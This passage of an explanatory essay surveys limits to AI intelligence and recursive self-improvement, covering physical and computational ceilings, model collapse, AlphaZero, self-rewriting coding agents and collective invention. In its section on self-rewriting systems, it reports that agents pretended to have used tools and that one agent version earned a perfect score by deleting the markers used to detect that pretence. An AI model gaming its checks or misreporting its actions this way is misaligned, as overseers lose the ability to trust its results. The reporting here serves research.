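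Ordinary silicon chips can't close this gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that they could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, 235 times what the Vera Rubin data centre achieves. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, and a single multiplication switches at least thirty transistors. Charging the wires between them takes still more energy.

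According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, chips would reach the silicon limit in about 16 years and Landauer's limit in about 46. Even Landauer's limit might not be final, since it applies only to erasing information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to undo each step, could in principle use less energy.

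The supply of energy leaves even more room for growth. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise about a hundredfold. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could multiply humanity's energy supply by 3,000, and collectors in space by a further billion. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for nearly four billion billion data centres of 100 megawatts. If their chips ran at Landauer's limit, these data centres would together do about 2 × 10²⁵ times as much computation as one such data centre does today.

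Two other limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region can hold, allows about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for a kilogram inside a sphere of ten-centimetre radius.

The human brain is far below these limits. It runs on about 20 watts and, by the estimates Hutter quotes, performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the higher figure, it performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 70,000 times fewer than Landauer's limit allows. These estimates are crude, but they would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for there to be any physical reason to expect a ceiling near the human level.

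The speed of light limits how large a single fast-thinking machine can be. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100 chip. A computer as wide as the Earth's orbit could host an enormous number of minds, but a single mind spread across it would think very slowly, because a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross it. The speed of light also slows expansion. Ord observes that growth beyond the solar system is slow and cubic, because the volume within reach increases with the cube of travel time. Computing power therefore cannot grow exponentially forever, although physics allows a great deal of exponential growth before it has to stop.

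### Problems that defeat computing power

Some problems get harder much faster than computers improve. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices, which takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. If computing power rises by a factor of 2 × 10²⁵, the step from one data centre to the entire output of the Sun, the largest puzzle within reach grows by only 84 choices.

Computational complexity theory studies which problems are like this. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP. If so, many problems whose solutions are easy to check, including practical ones in scheduling and circuit design, have no method that solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) reviews six objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised to an intelligence explosion, including one based on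 complexity. Yampolskiy had argued earlier that such problems would always be solvable only approximately, and that better solutions would come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

The earlier claim seems too strong, because a more intelligent solver can find better shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues point out that many complexity limits apply only to the worst cases, and that approximate methods often do well in practice. Chess programs beat every human without having solved chess. Hutter guesses that the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player, yet programs have still become better at Go.

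Complexity theory also rests partly on conjectures. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that solving a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that have produced candidate refutations of it.

Yampolskiy gives checkers as a better example of a hard ceiling. Researchers have solved the game, so more intelligence can't improve on the best play. In his reply to Walsh, he adds that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

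### Chaos and missing knowledge

In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose forecast errors double every two days. Measuring the system's present state a thousand times more precisely allows ten more doublings, which extends the forecast by twenty days. Another twenty days requires measurements a thousand times more precise again. A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't replace them.

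Genewein and colleagues note a related limit. If nobody can simulate an organism, economy or society precisely enough, experiments on it have to run in real time, however quickly the experimenter thinks. Building things also takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible. Intelligence is still useful in a chaotic world. For example, engineers can build a dam without being able to predict which day the river will flood ten years from now.

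Even a perfect reasoner can fail for lack of knowledge. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will have noticed the pattern and will say yes again. But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. More intelligence would not have helped the intelligent player, because nothing in the first twelve rounds indicated the danger.

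AIXI, too, would need observations to find out which environment it is in, even though it makes fewer prediction errors than any other agent, averaged over all computable environments. This rules out a mind that works out everything from first principles. It doesn't settle how much a better reasoner could learn from the data people already have, or how much better it would be at choosing the next experiment.

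### Undecidable questions

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of expressing basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. Both results apply however large or fast the computer is.

This means no self-improving AI can have a general procedure that correctly predicts how every possible successor will behave. But a designer only has to judge the designs it is considering, and it can stick to designs it knows how to analyse. Human programmers have the same limitation and still write programs that work. Yampolskiy accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but he doesn't think this prevents an intelligence explosion, because a system can be superintelligent without solving them.

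### The lowest ceiling

The limits described so far are probably not what would first stop a real AI system. Ord lists six ceilings, which run roughly from the most distant to the nearest:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even an optimal reasoner would need to do experiments, and it could lose a game that was unfair from the start.
2. **Intelligence per unit of resource.** The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, so a mind that needed more than one would have to wait a long time.
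3. **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits.
4. **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of computing power than some unknown alternative.
5. **Training data.** Existing data leaves out much of what people know, especially what they can't put into words or what depends on context.
6. **The starting system.** Improvement may stall early because of flaws in the AI that began the process.

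A process of improvement stops at the first ceiling it reaches. If training data runs out at twice the human level, improvement stops there, even if physics would allow a million times more. According to Ord, people who discuss self-improvement sometimes assume that it would stop only at the ceiling listed first here, so they picture the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational, though it might be neither. Intelligence explosions that begin with different systems might also end at different levels.

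The lower ceilings are usually easier to raise. Engineers can get past the limits of silicon by inventing another kind of chip, and researchers can collect more data or replace a faulty starting system. Reaching one of these ceilings therefore pauses progress rather than ending it permanently. The length of the pause depends on how hard the ceiling is to raise, and inventing a new kind of chip could take decades.

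A distant ceiling on a system's ability is hard to detect from the system's growth. In the standard logistic model, the growth rate is k(1 − A/C), where A is the system's ability, C is the ceiling and k is the growth rate without a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times the present level, the growth rate is 99 percent of k. If the ceiling is a million times the present level, the growth rate is 99.9999 percent of k, and nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell the two cases apart.

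### Whether speed counts

Much of the improvement that physics permits would only make AI faster, and Hutter asks whether greater speed would make it more intelligent. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If someone speeds up the whole simulation, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Outside observers soon can't follow what is happening, but the inhabitants make the same decisions they would have made at the original speed. Computing power has increased greatly, but it isn't clear that anyone has become more intelligent.

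Speeding up a single mind, by contrast, lets it think longer about each decision, so its choices should improve. But new observations reach it more slowly relative to its thoughts, and Hutter suspects there may be a limit to what thought can do with limited information. He also asks whether a program is more intelligent than a slower one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

Vinge raises the same doubt with the example of a dog's mind that runs at enormous speed but perhaps never reaches a human insight, and Walsh uses a similar example. Yampolskiy is not persuaded, because IQ tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher. He adds that an old Intel 286 processor can't recognise live speech, but could if it ran fast enough. He regards the dog argument as speculation until someone can test an accurate simulation of a dog's brain. The processor example only shows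 that speed helps when a suitable program already exists, and a dog's mind may not have one.

In some tasks, speed does produce better answers. A chess program with more time looks further ahead and finds better moves. Many other algorithms also improve with time, but Hutter notes that they tend to level off below the best possible result on realistic learning problems.

Extra speed matters for takeoff because researchers who work ten times as fast make more discoveries per year. It matters less for whether intelligence has an upper limit, because running a system faster will not help it solve a problem it could not solve even with unlimited time.

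### Lenski's bacteria

Improvement can be very slow even when no upper limit is apparent. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria from a common ancestor, in flasks with a limited supply of glucose. Each day, researchers move one percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows for between six and seven generations. They also freeze samples at regular intervals, so they can thaw the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. They measure fitness as the ratio of the descendants' growth rate to the ancestor's.

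In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski analysed 50,000 generations of these data. A power law, which has no maximum, fitted them better than a curve that levels off. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later ones more accurately.

By the end, the bacteria were growing about 70 percent faster than their ancestor. But the exponent of the power law was only about one-tenth, so doubling the number of generations raises fitness by about 7 percent. Doubling fitness from there would take roughly a thousand times as many generations. That is about 50 million, or 20,000 years at the laboratory's pace.

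The power law can't hold forever, since it would eventually require bacteria to divide instantly. A ceiling must exist even though the best-fitting curve doesn't have one. Any curve fitted to AI progress could also be wrong about whether there is a ceiling, including one that levels off.

After about 31,500 generations, some bacteria in one of the twelve populations overcame a limit by beginning to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the beginning but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. The population then became several times larger.

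The comparison with AI is imperfect because the bacteria lack Good's loop. A fitter bacterium is no better at producing useful mutations, so the experiment shows what happens when improvements continue but don't make later ones easier to find.

### No limit, or a limit too distant to matter

Yampolskiy suggests that limits to intelligence definitely exist but may be too far away to affect an intelligence explosion. In a note they describe as rough, Davidson and colleagues estimate how far away the limits are in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They find that effective compute could grow by about 13 factors of ten from better software, 6 from better chips and 5 from making more chips with energy available on Earth. That gives 24 in total, or 33 with all the energy of the Sun.

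The software figure is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. A model that needed 10²⁹ operations to learn as much would be five factors of ten less efficient than a person. They add another 4 to 12 factors of ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best possible learning algorithm. The total is 9 to 17 factors of ten, with 13 in the middle. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware was implausible even with better algorithms, but he offered no calculation.

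Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute currently grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, it would take 24 years to reach the limit of what is available on Earth, which is 24 factors of ten away. Even an intelligence explosion that compressed ten years of this growth into one would cover only ten of those 24 factors.

It is much less clear how much intelligence this computing power would produce. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, 24 increases add only 24 equal steps, and nobody knows how large one step is. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make present systems good at everything. Much of their recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and progress may level off on tasks where it can't.

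Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least for large collectives of AI systems. Hutter likewise finds no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale.

The distance to the nearest ceiling matters more for takeoff than whether intelligence has an ultimate limit. A ceiling at a thousand times human ability would rule out unbounded growth but still allow a fast takeoff, whereas one 10 percent above the best human researchers would keep AI from getting far beyond human level until someone found a way past it. The known limits of physics and mathematics give no reason to expect such a low ceiling, but the limits of training data, present algorithms or the starting system could still produce one.

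## Whether a system can keep improving without outside information

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can build another machine more complicated than itself, in 1949 lectures published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He found that common sense supports both answers. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the new machine plus rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. But living things descend from much simpler ancestors, which suggests that complexity can also increase over generations.

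Von Neumann conjectured that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above the minimum can build machines at least as complex as themselves, in a process that can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, but he had no way to measure "complication", which he described only loosely as the ability to do difficult and involved things.

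He did, however, design a machine that could reproduce. One part builds any machine from a description, another copies descriptions, and a controller switches between them. If the machine receives a description of itself, it builds a duplicate and attaches a copy of the description. The description can also specify an extra device, D. A random change to that part of the description gives the offspring a different device, D′, which later generations inherit.

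Nothing in this design determines whether D′ is better than D. Von Neumann listed evolution towards more efficient machines among his main questions, but noted that an answer would need a clearer definition of efficiency. He also held that a machine is good or bad only relative to its surroundings. In nature, the surroundings determine which variants survive, but a self-improving AI needs some other way to select which variants to keep.

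Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply the threshold to the AI systems behind chatbots. They suggest that fully autonomous self-improvement requires introspection, the ability of a system to simulate its own workings and decide what to change. They find no evidence that present models can do this completely. But introspection may not be necessary for Good's loop. Engineers improve neural networks by trying changes and measuring the results, without understanding most of what happens inside the networks, and an AI could do the same.

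### Proof as the check

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter check in 2003. His Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. One part of the program acts on the environment while another searches for proofs.

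The machine searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now will bring more expected utility than continuing with the old one. Since the old program would keep searching for other rewrites, the proof must account for whatever the machine might gain by waiting. Once the machine finds such a proof, it switches. The new program may contain a different proof searcher, so the machine can also improve how it searches for improvements.

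Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) stress in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that the starting axioms tightly constrain the machine. It can replace them only with theorems that follow from them, and it can change its utility function only if the change is an improvement under the old one. But the machine can also use observations from its environment as premises, so it isn't limited to what its designers knew.

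A bigger problem is that few useful changes can be proved useful in advance. Nobody can prove that a new training method will make a neural network better at programming, so engineers have to try it. Yampolskiy adds a difficulty from logic in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. By Löb's theorem, a consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine may be unable to certify a successor that reasons as it does. Zhang and colleagues report that practical systems rely on tests instead of proofs.

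### What an isolated program can gain

In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), the computer scientist Matt Mahoney asked a mailing list for a model of agents that improve themselves without outside instructions or an outside test of fitness. This excludes genetic algorithms, which make random changes and keep the variants that score best, because the agent doesn't choose how variants are scored.

Mahoney later proved a limit on such programs, and Yampolskiy summarises the result. Suppose each program in a series writes the next, and each successor eventually overtakes its predecessor on some score and stays ahead. The information in the nth program, measured by the length of the shortest description that produces it, then grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because the first program and the number n are enough to specify the nth program, which anyone can reach by running each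 program in turn. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million generations add only about 20 bits, apart from a fixed constant.

Hegelich and colleagues argue that connecting a finite number of such programs doesn't remove this kind of limit.

The result is correct, but the length of a program's description is a poor guide to its ability. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game has a short description, because the rules of chess are short. A long list of random digits is useless despite its long description. A successor could contain only a few more bits than its ancestor and still find the same answers a billion times faster. One reply to a similar argument, in the LessWrong discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, is that a machine can build only machines it could simulate, but the finished machine may run much faster than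 the simulation.

Yampolskiy also presents an argument that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program can rewrite itself and then solve a problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could already solve the problem before it changed. This is true only if "could solve" allows unlimited time.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) makes that condition explicit. Lu considers all the yes-or-no tasks that a computer could settle with a given source of outside answers and no limit on time or memory. A self-improving agent may replace its solver, its tests and even the part that designs the improvements. But if a computer can carry out each of these changes, one fixed program can simulate the whole sequence, so any task the agent learns to decide was already in the original class. Self-revision therefore does not get around Turing's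 result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

This does not limit practical improvement. Lu gives the example of an agent that works out answers slowly and stores them in a table. The table can grow forever, letting the agent answer more and more questions quickly without leaving the class. Humans might also belong to the same class as machines far more intelligent than they are, since the class ignores how long a task takes.

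Lu also shows that a finite amount of outside information can sometimes be enough. Suppose a teacher adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number, using the same positions every time, and says whether the total is odd or even. The learner knows this but not which positions the teacher uses. If it asks about 3, 5 and 6 and hears "even, odd, odd", the teacher could be using the last two digits or only the third from last. If it asks about 3, 5 and 1 instead, the answers leave only one possibility, and the learner can answer correctly for every number without the teacher.

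The guarantee depends on knowing the form of the rule beforehand. Lu proves that no general procedure can read arbitrary code and work out which questions would be enough. A scientist, human or artificial, often doesn't know the form of the rule, and so can't be sure the observations so far are sufficient.

### Training on a model's own output

Language models can produce unlimited text, so it may seem that one could train its successor without any new data. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this alone gives no direction of improvement. Suppose a successor R learns to predict the output of a model Q. Its average error, on the standard measure, is

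H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the unpredictability of Q's output, which R can't change. The second measures how much R's probabilities differ from Q's. It is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible student is an exact copy of its teacher.

In practice, the student sees only a sample. Zenil and colleagues study this in a simple model with a fixed list of possible outputs. Each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one. The chance that two random outputs differ, a measure of diversity, falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With samples of 1,000, diversity halves after about 693 generations, and eventually only one output remains.

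Real language models can degenerate in a similar way, which is called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then each successor on text from the previous model. Unusual material disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly distorted text. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original text.

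Later work shows that the outcome depends on how people use the synthetic data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. But Zhang and colleagues cite research by Elvis Dohmatob and others in which even a tiny share of synthetic data stopped larger training sets from improving performance. Zenil and colleagues argue that such results don't contradict each other, because they concern different ways of updating a model.

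According to Zenil and colleagues, outside data need not always make up some fixed minimum share of the training data. In another simple model, each generation trains on a share α of outside data and a share 1 − α of the previous generation's output, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, both the share and the remaining fraction of the original error are down to 1 percent by the 99th generation, and both keep falling towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The shares can shrink towards zero and still eliminate the error in the long run, as long as their sum grows without limit. When the model learns from finite samples, the samples must also grow fast enough to keep random errors small compared with the correction from outside data.

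A system can keep improving for a while without new data, because as it becomes more capable it can get more out of the data it has. This improvement has a limit, because no calculation can produce more information about the world than its inputs contain (the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory). But few systems extract all the information in their data. For example, if one entry in a list of 1,024 is marked, the list contains ten bits of information about where the mark is. A searcher with time to read half the list gains 5.5 bits on average, while one with time to read it all gains ten.

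### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

Tom Schaul's *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) gives three conditions under which an agent can keep improving in a closed system, one that takes in nothing from outside. The agent's feedback must be informative and match what an outside observer cares about, its experience must cover a wide enough range of situations, and it must have enough capacity and computing power.

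AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, meets these conditions for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It learned only by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, AlphaZero uses these estimates to search ahead, which usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. It then trains the network to imitate the search and to predict the result of the game. The improved network makes later searches better, and these give the network better moves to imitate. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

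AlphaZero also learned from its own output. It generated all its training games, but it avoided collapse because the search and the game results provided a signal for correcting the network. Zenil and colleagues count the rules of a game as an outside check because nothing the program learns can alter them. Schaul would call the same system closed, since no new data enters it. They disagree mostly about whether the rules, which people supplied and which determine who wins, are part of the system.

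The same is true of a program that invents proofs for a proof checker, or one that rewrites code and measures how fast it runs. People may contribute almost none of the training data in these cases. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on self-generated interactions, in simulations and in the real world, could relieve a shortage of human-written data. But the results of real-world interactions are outside information.

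An AI meant to become more intelligent in general has no fixed measure of success like winning in chess. Zenil and colleagues point out that it may have to improve its own tests as it goes along. It could then wrongly count an answer as a success because the answer agrees with its own judgments.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that language models largely fail to correct their reasoning when they criticise their own answers without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In one study of literary translation, revision mainly improved fluency and style, while accuracy improved less consistently.

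*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with trial and error, using outside tests. The system starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent rewrites this program to produce new versions of itself, and each version attempts a set of coding problems. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including mediocre ones, because a weak version may have strong descendants.

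The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. This is a limited form of Good's loop. Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so a better coder should also be better at rewriting itself. But the language model, the tests, and the method for choosing which version to modify next stayed the same throughout.

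In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from pretending to have used tools. The test was not an outside check because the agents could edit it, and one version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the pretence.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detected a problem with its own measurements. The system ran experiments to find the best way to train a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) for a logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different training methods, and another agent used the results to plan the next round. The system had an internal test and could also submit models to the competition's public leaderboard.

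| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents raised the score on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score jumped, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When an agent reduced training on those puzzles, their internal score fell but the leaderboard score did not. The system then stopped maximising the internal score and looked for changes that might improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. The final model came eighth among about 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader's 0.87.

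Shi and colleagues consider this a genuine discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That change was useful, but the system could detect that its internal score was misleading only by comparing it with the leaderboard score. People had supplied that outside check, along with fixed rules that made the leaderboard authoritative and told the system to pay attention to any gap between the two scores. The result also comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

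*EvoTrainer* (2026) takes a similar approach. When its existing measurements can't explain what is happening in training, it adds new ones, such as a measure of how varied the model's attempts are. Adding measurements helps a system find faults in its tests, but it still needs an independent result to show which measurement to trust.

### Improvements too small to detect

Even an honest outside test may be too noisy to guide improvement. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied 1,030 runs of seven methods by which agents improve their own instructions, memories or supporting code while the language model stays fixed. They argue that such methods stall because the tests can't reliably identify the better versions, even though the agents do produce some.

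To check this, they generated 100 alternative sets of instructions for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line computer work. Choosing the best set for each task raised the success rate about 3.4 percentage points more than luck could explain, so some of the instructions were better. But when they used a single trial run to pick the better of two sets, they picked correctly only 49.7 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Language models judging the sets did no better, at 45 to 49 percent.

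Smaller improvements are much harder to confirm, because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Researchers typically claim that a new method beats its closest rival by about 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues calculate that confirming a lead of this size on Terminal-Bench takes about 23 independent runs of each method, and a lead of 1.2 points takes 181. A loop could therefore stop improving well below the limits of its hardware or algorithms because finding out which changes help would take too many runs.

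Large gains are easy to detect but may not be real. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest reported improvements and found that adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90 percent of the gain. Often the sentence was just an instruction to use the only answer format the grader accepted. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

These results don't apply to every kind of self-improvement, because the underlying models never changed and the tests were small. Retraining a model can produce much larger effects, but each trial takes far more computation, so researchers often judge a method by a shorter run or a smaller dataset. Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues warn in *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* that such tests can favour candidates that look good early and fail later.

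An agent's changes to itself can also undo earlier progress. *SEAGym* (2026) tracks what self-revising agents gain and lose. One agent went from solving 34 of 80 training tasks to 43, gaining 13 and losing 4. Partway through, its score had dropped to 6. Another agent gained 3.6 points on tasks like those it had practised but lost 2.5 on unfamiliar ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people want the agent to do.

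### Open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things, such as designs, theories or strategies, that an observer finds both novel and learnable. The products are novel if later ones become harder to predict from what the observer knew at any earlier point, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier products makes later ones easier to predict.

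Random noise fails this test because studying past noise doesn't help anyone predict what comes next. A clock fails because it soon becomes predictable. Mathematics passes the test for a human observer because new theorems are surprising, but people who have studied the earlier ones can understand them.

A system can meet this definition without open-ended improvement, in which ability never levels off. For example, it could produce an endless series of new and learnable games without ever getting better at designing them. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the observer. A chess program may be open-ended for a beginner but not for a stronger program that can predict all its moves.

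Programs that simulate evolution show how hard it is to keep novelty going. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions, and then hosts evolved resistance to them. But major innovations eventually stopped appearing, and other artificial-life systems have tended to level off in the same way.

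One likely reason is that their worlds are too simple. In Tierra, a program only had to copy itself efficiently, and short programs could do that very well. Once they had adapted, more complexity brought little advantage. On Earth, organisms keep creating new problems and opportunities for each other. For example, trees give climbing animals a place to live, and those animals are food for predators that hunt in trees. Von Neumann's point about surroundings applies here too. A machine may be able to build more complex machines, but complexity is unlikely to keep increasing if the surroundings don't favor it.

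Hegelich and colleagues make a similar claim about intelligence, that performance under any fixed purpose eventually reaches a ceiling. They propose that an AI should create new purposes as the old ones are used up. Their theory is speculative and doesn't give a reliable way to tell a worthwhile purpose from a pointless one.

### Which questions are worth asking

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks checks by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's evaluation of its own work. Across the research it surveys, self-improvement is strongest where the checks are most reliable. But the paper treats choosing what to check as a separate problem that a better checker wouldn't solve.

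In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, however strange the theorem, but it will also accept an unlimited number of theorems that nobody cares about, such as the sums of particular pairs of large numbers. Someone has to decide which questions, such as one about prime numbers, deserve ten years of work.

It's difficult to train an AI to choose research questions because the feedback is slow and ambiguous. Code can be tested within seconds, but the value of a research question may become clear only decades later, when the answer turns out to be useful in another field. Even then, nobody can observe what the researchers would have discovered if they had worked on something else. The standard for judging questions may also change, since a discovery can alter people's views of which problems matter.

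Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, but judging which questions are worth pursuing doesn't have the same advantage. Yampolskiy regards testing intelligence above one's own level as an unsolved problem. It is manageable for some tasks. A weak chess player, for example, can see who has won a game between two grandmasters. The same player can't tell which of two unfamiliar research programmes in physics is more promising, and may not understand either.

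AI can learn from human judgements about which questions are important, but those judgements are outside information. They may also become less useful as AI moves beyond what people understand. People aren't especially reliable at choosing questions, so an AI wouldn't have to be perfect to do better.

AI research has an advantage here because its goal can be fairly narrow. A question is worth asking if the answer helps to build a better AI, and researchers can test that by training the next system. For large models, each test may take weeks, and it can miss ideas that only help several generations later. Still, an AI that is good at choosing machine learning experiments might be enough for an intelligence explosion, even if it can't judge the value of every scientific question. That could remain true at least until the tests used to score its successors stop measuring the abilities that matter.

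## Whether enhancement requires coordinated collective effort

Arguments about an intelligence explosion usually picture a single machine improving itself, as Good did. But groups have done most of the enhancing so far, and no one person could build a modern computer. People who say that enhancement needs coordinated collective effort may mean any of four things:

- Enhancement needs many minds, because one mind can't get far alone.
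- The minds have to coordinate, by dividing up the work and sharing results.
- Some of the minds have to be human.
- The work has to take place across the whole economy, because no single laboratory can do enough of it.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A thousand AI systems doing research in one data centre could coordinate closely, but none would be human and all would belong to one laboratory. Rival companies that copy each other's products spread progress across the economy without coordinating.

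### Engelbart's groups

In a 1962 paper, Engelbart set out his programme for augmenting human intellect, which he defined as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", understand it and solve it (quoted in Nielsen 2015). He wanted a system, not just a set of clever tricks, in which hunches and trial and error would have a place alongside better concepts, notation, methods and computers.

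He later divided an organisation's work into three levels. A hospital treats patients (level A), improves how it treats them (level B), and improves how it makes improvements (level C), for instance by learning which kinds of trial give reliable answers. This is Good's loop with a group of people in place of the machine. If level B raises the hospital's output by 5 percent a year, output is 2.7 times as high after twenty years. If level C also adds one percentage point to the growth rate each year, output is 14.6 times as high.

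Engelbart's team also built computer tools and used them to build better ones. In 1968 it showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Much of this eventually spread around the world, but the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else.

### Collective brains

Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, argued in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016) that inventions come mainly from networks of people who learn from each other. They gave more weight to lucky accidents, new combinations of old ideas and small improvements than to lone geniuses.

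A model that Henrich published in 2004 gives one reason why numbers might matter. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, and a few learners surpass the person they copied. Average skill then changes by about

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is eight times β, a population needs about 1,700 learners just to keep the skill. For a harder skill, with α ten times β, it needs about 12,400.

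Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish remains in older layers there but not in recent ones. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd later compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with 250 times as many, had 71. In a computer game that Maxime Derex and colleagues ran in 2013, larger groups were also better at keeping and improving virtual tool designs.

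Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed the archaeological part of this in 2016, arguing that the models make doubtful assumptions about how people learn and that population size often fails to predict the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools. The environment may matter more. Tasmanians, for example, may have given up fishing because other food was more worth the effort. The experiments are harder to dismiss, but they involve small groups and simple tasks.

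Even if the model is right about people, it doesn't apply directly to software. Copying a program loses nothing, and engineers can keep the best version while they test variations on it, so a small population of programs need not lose skills. More programs would still produce more variations, but in this model each tenfold increase in their number adds only a fixed amount of skill.

### Chollet's civilisation

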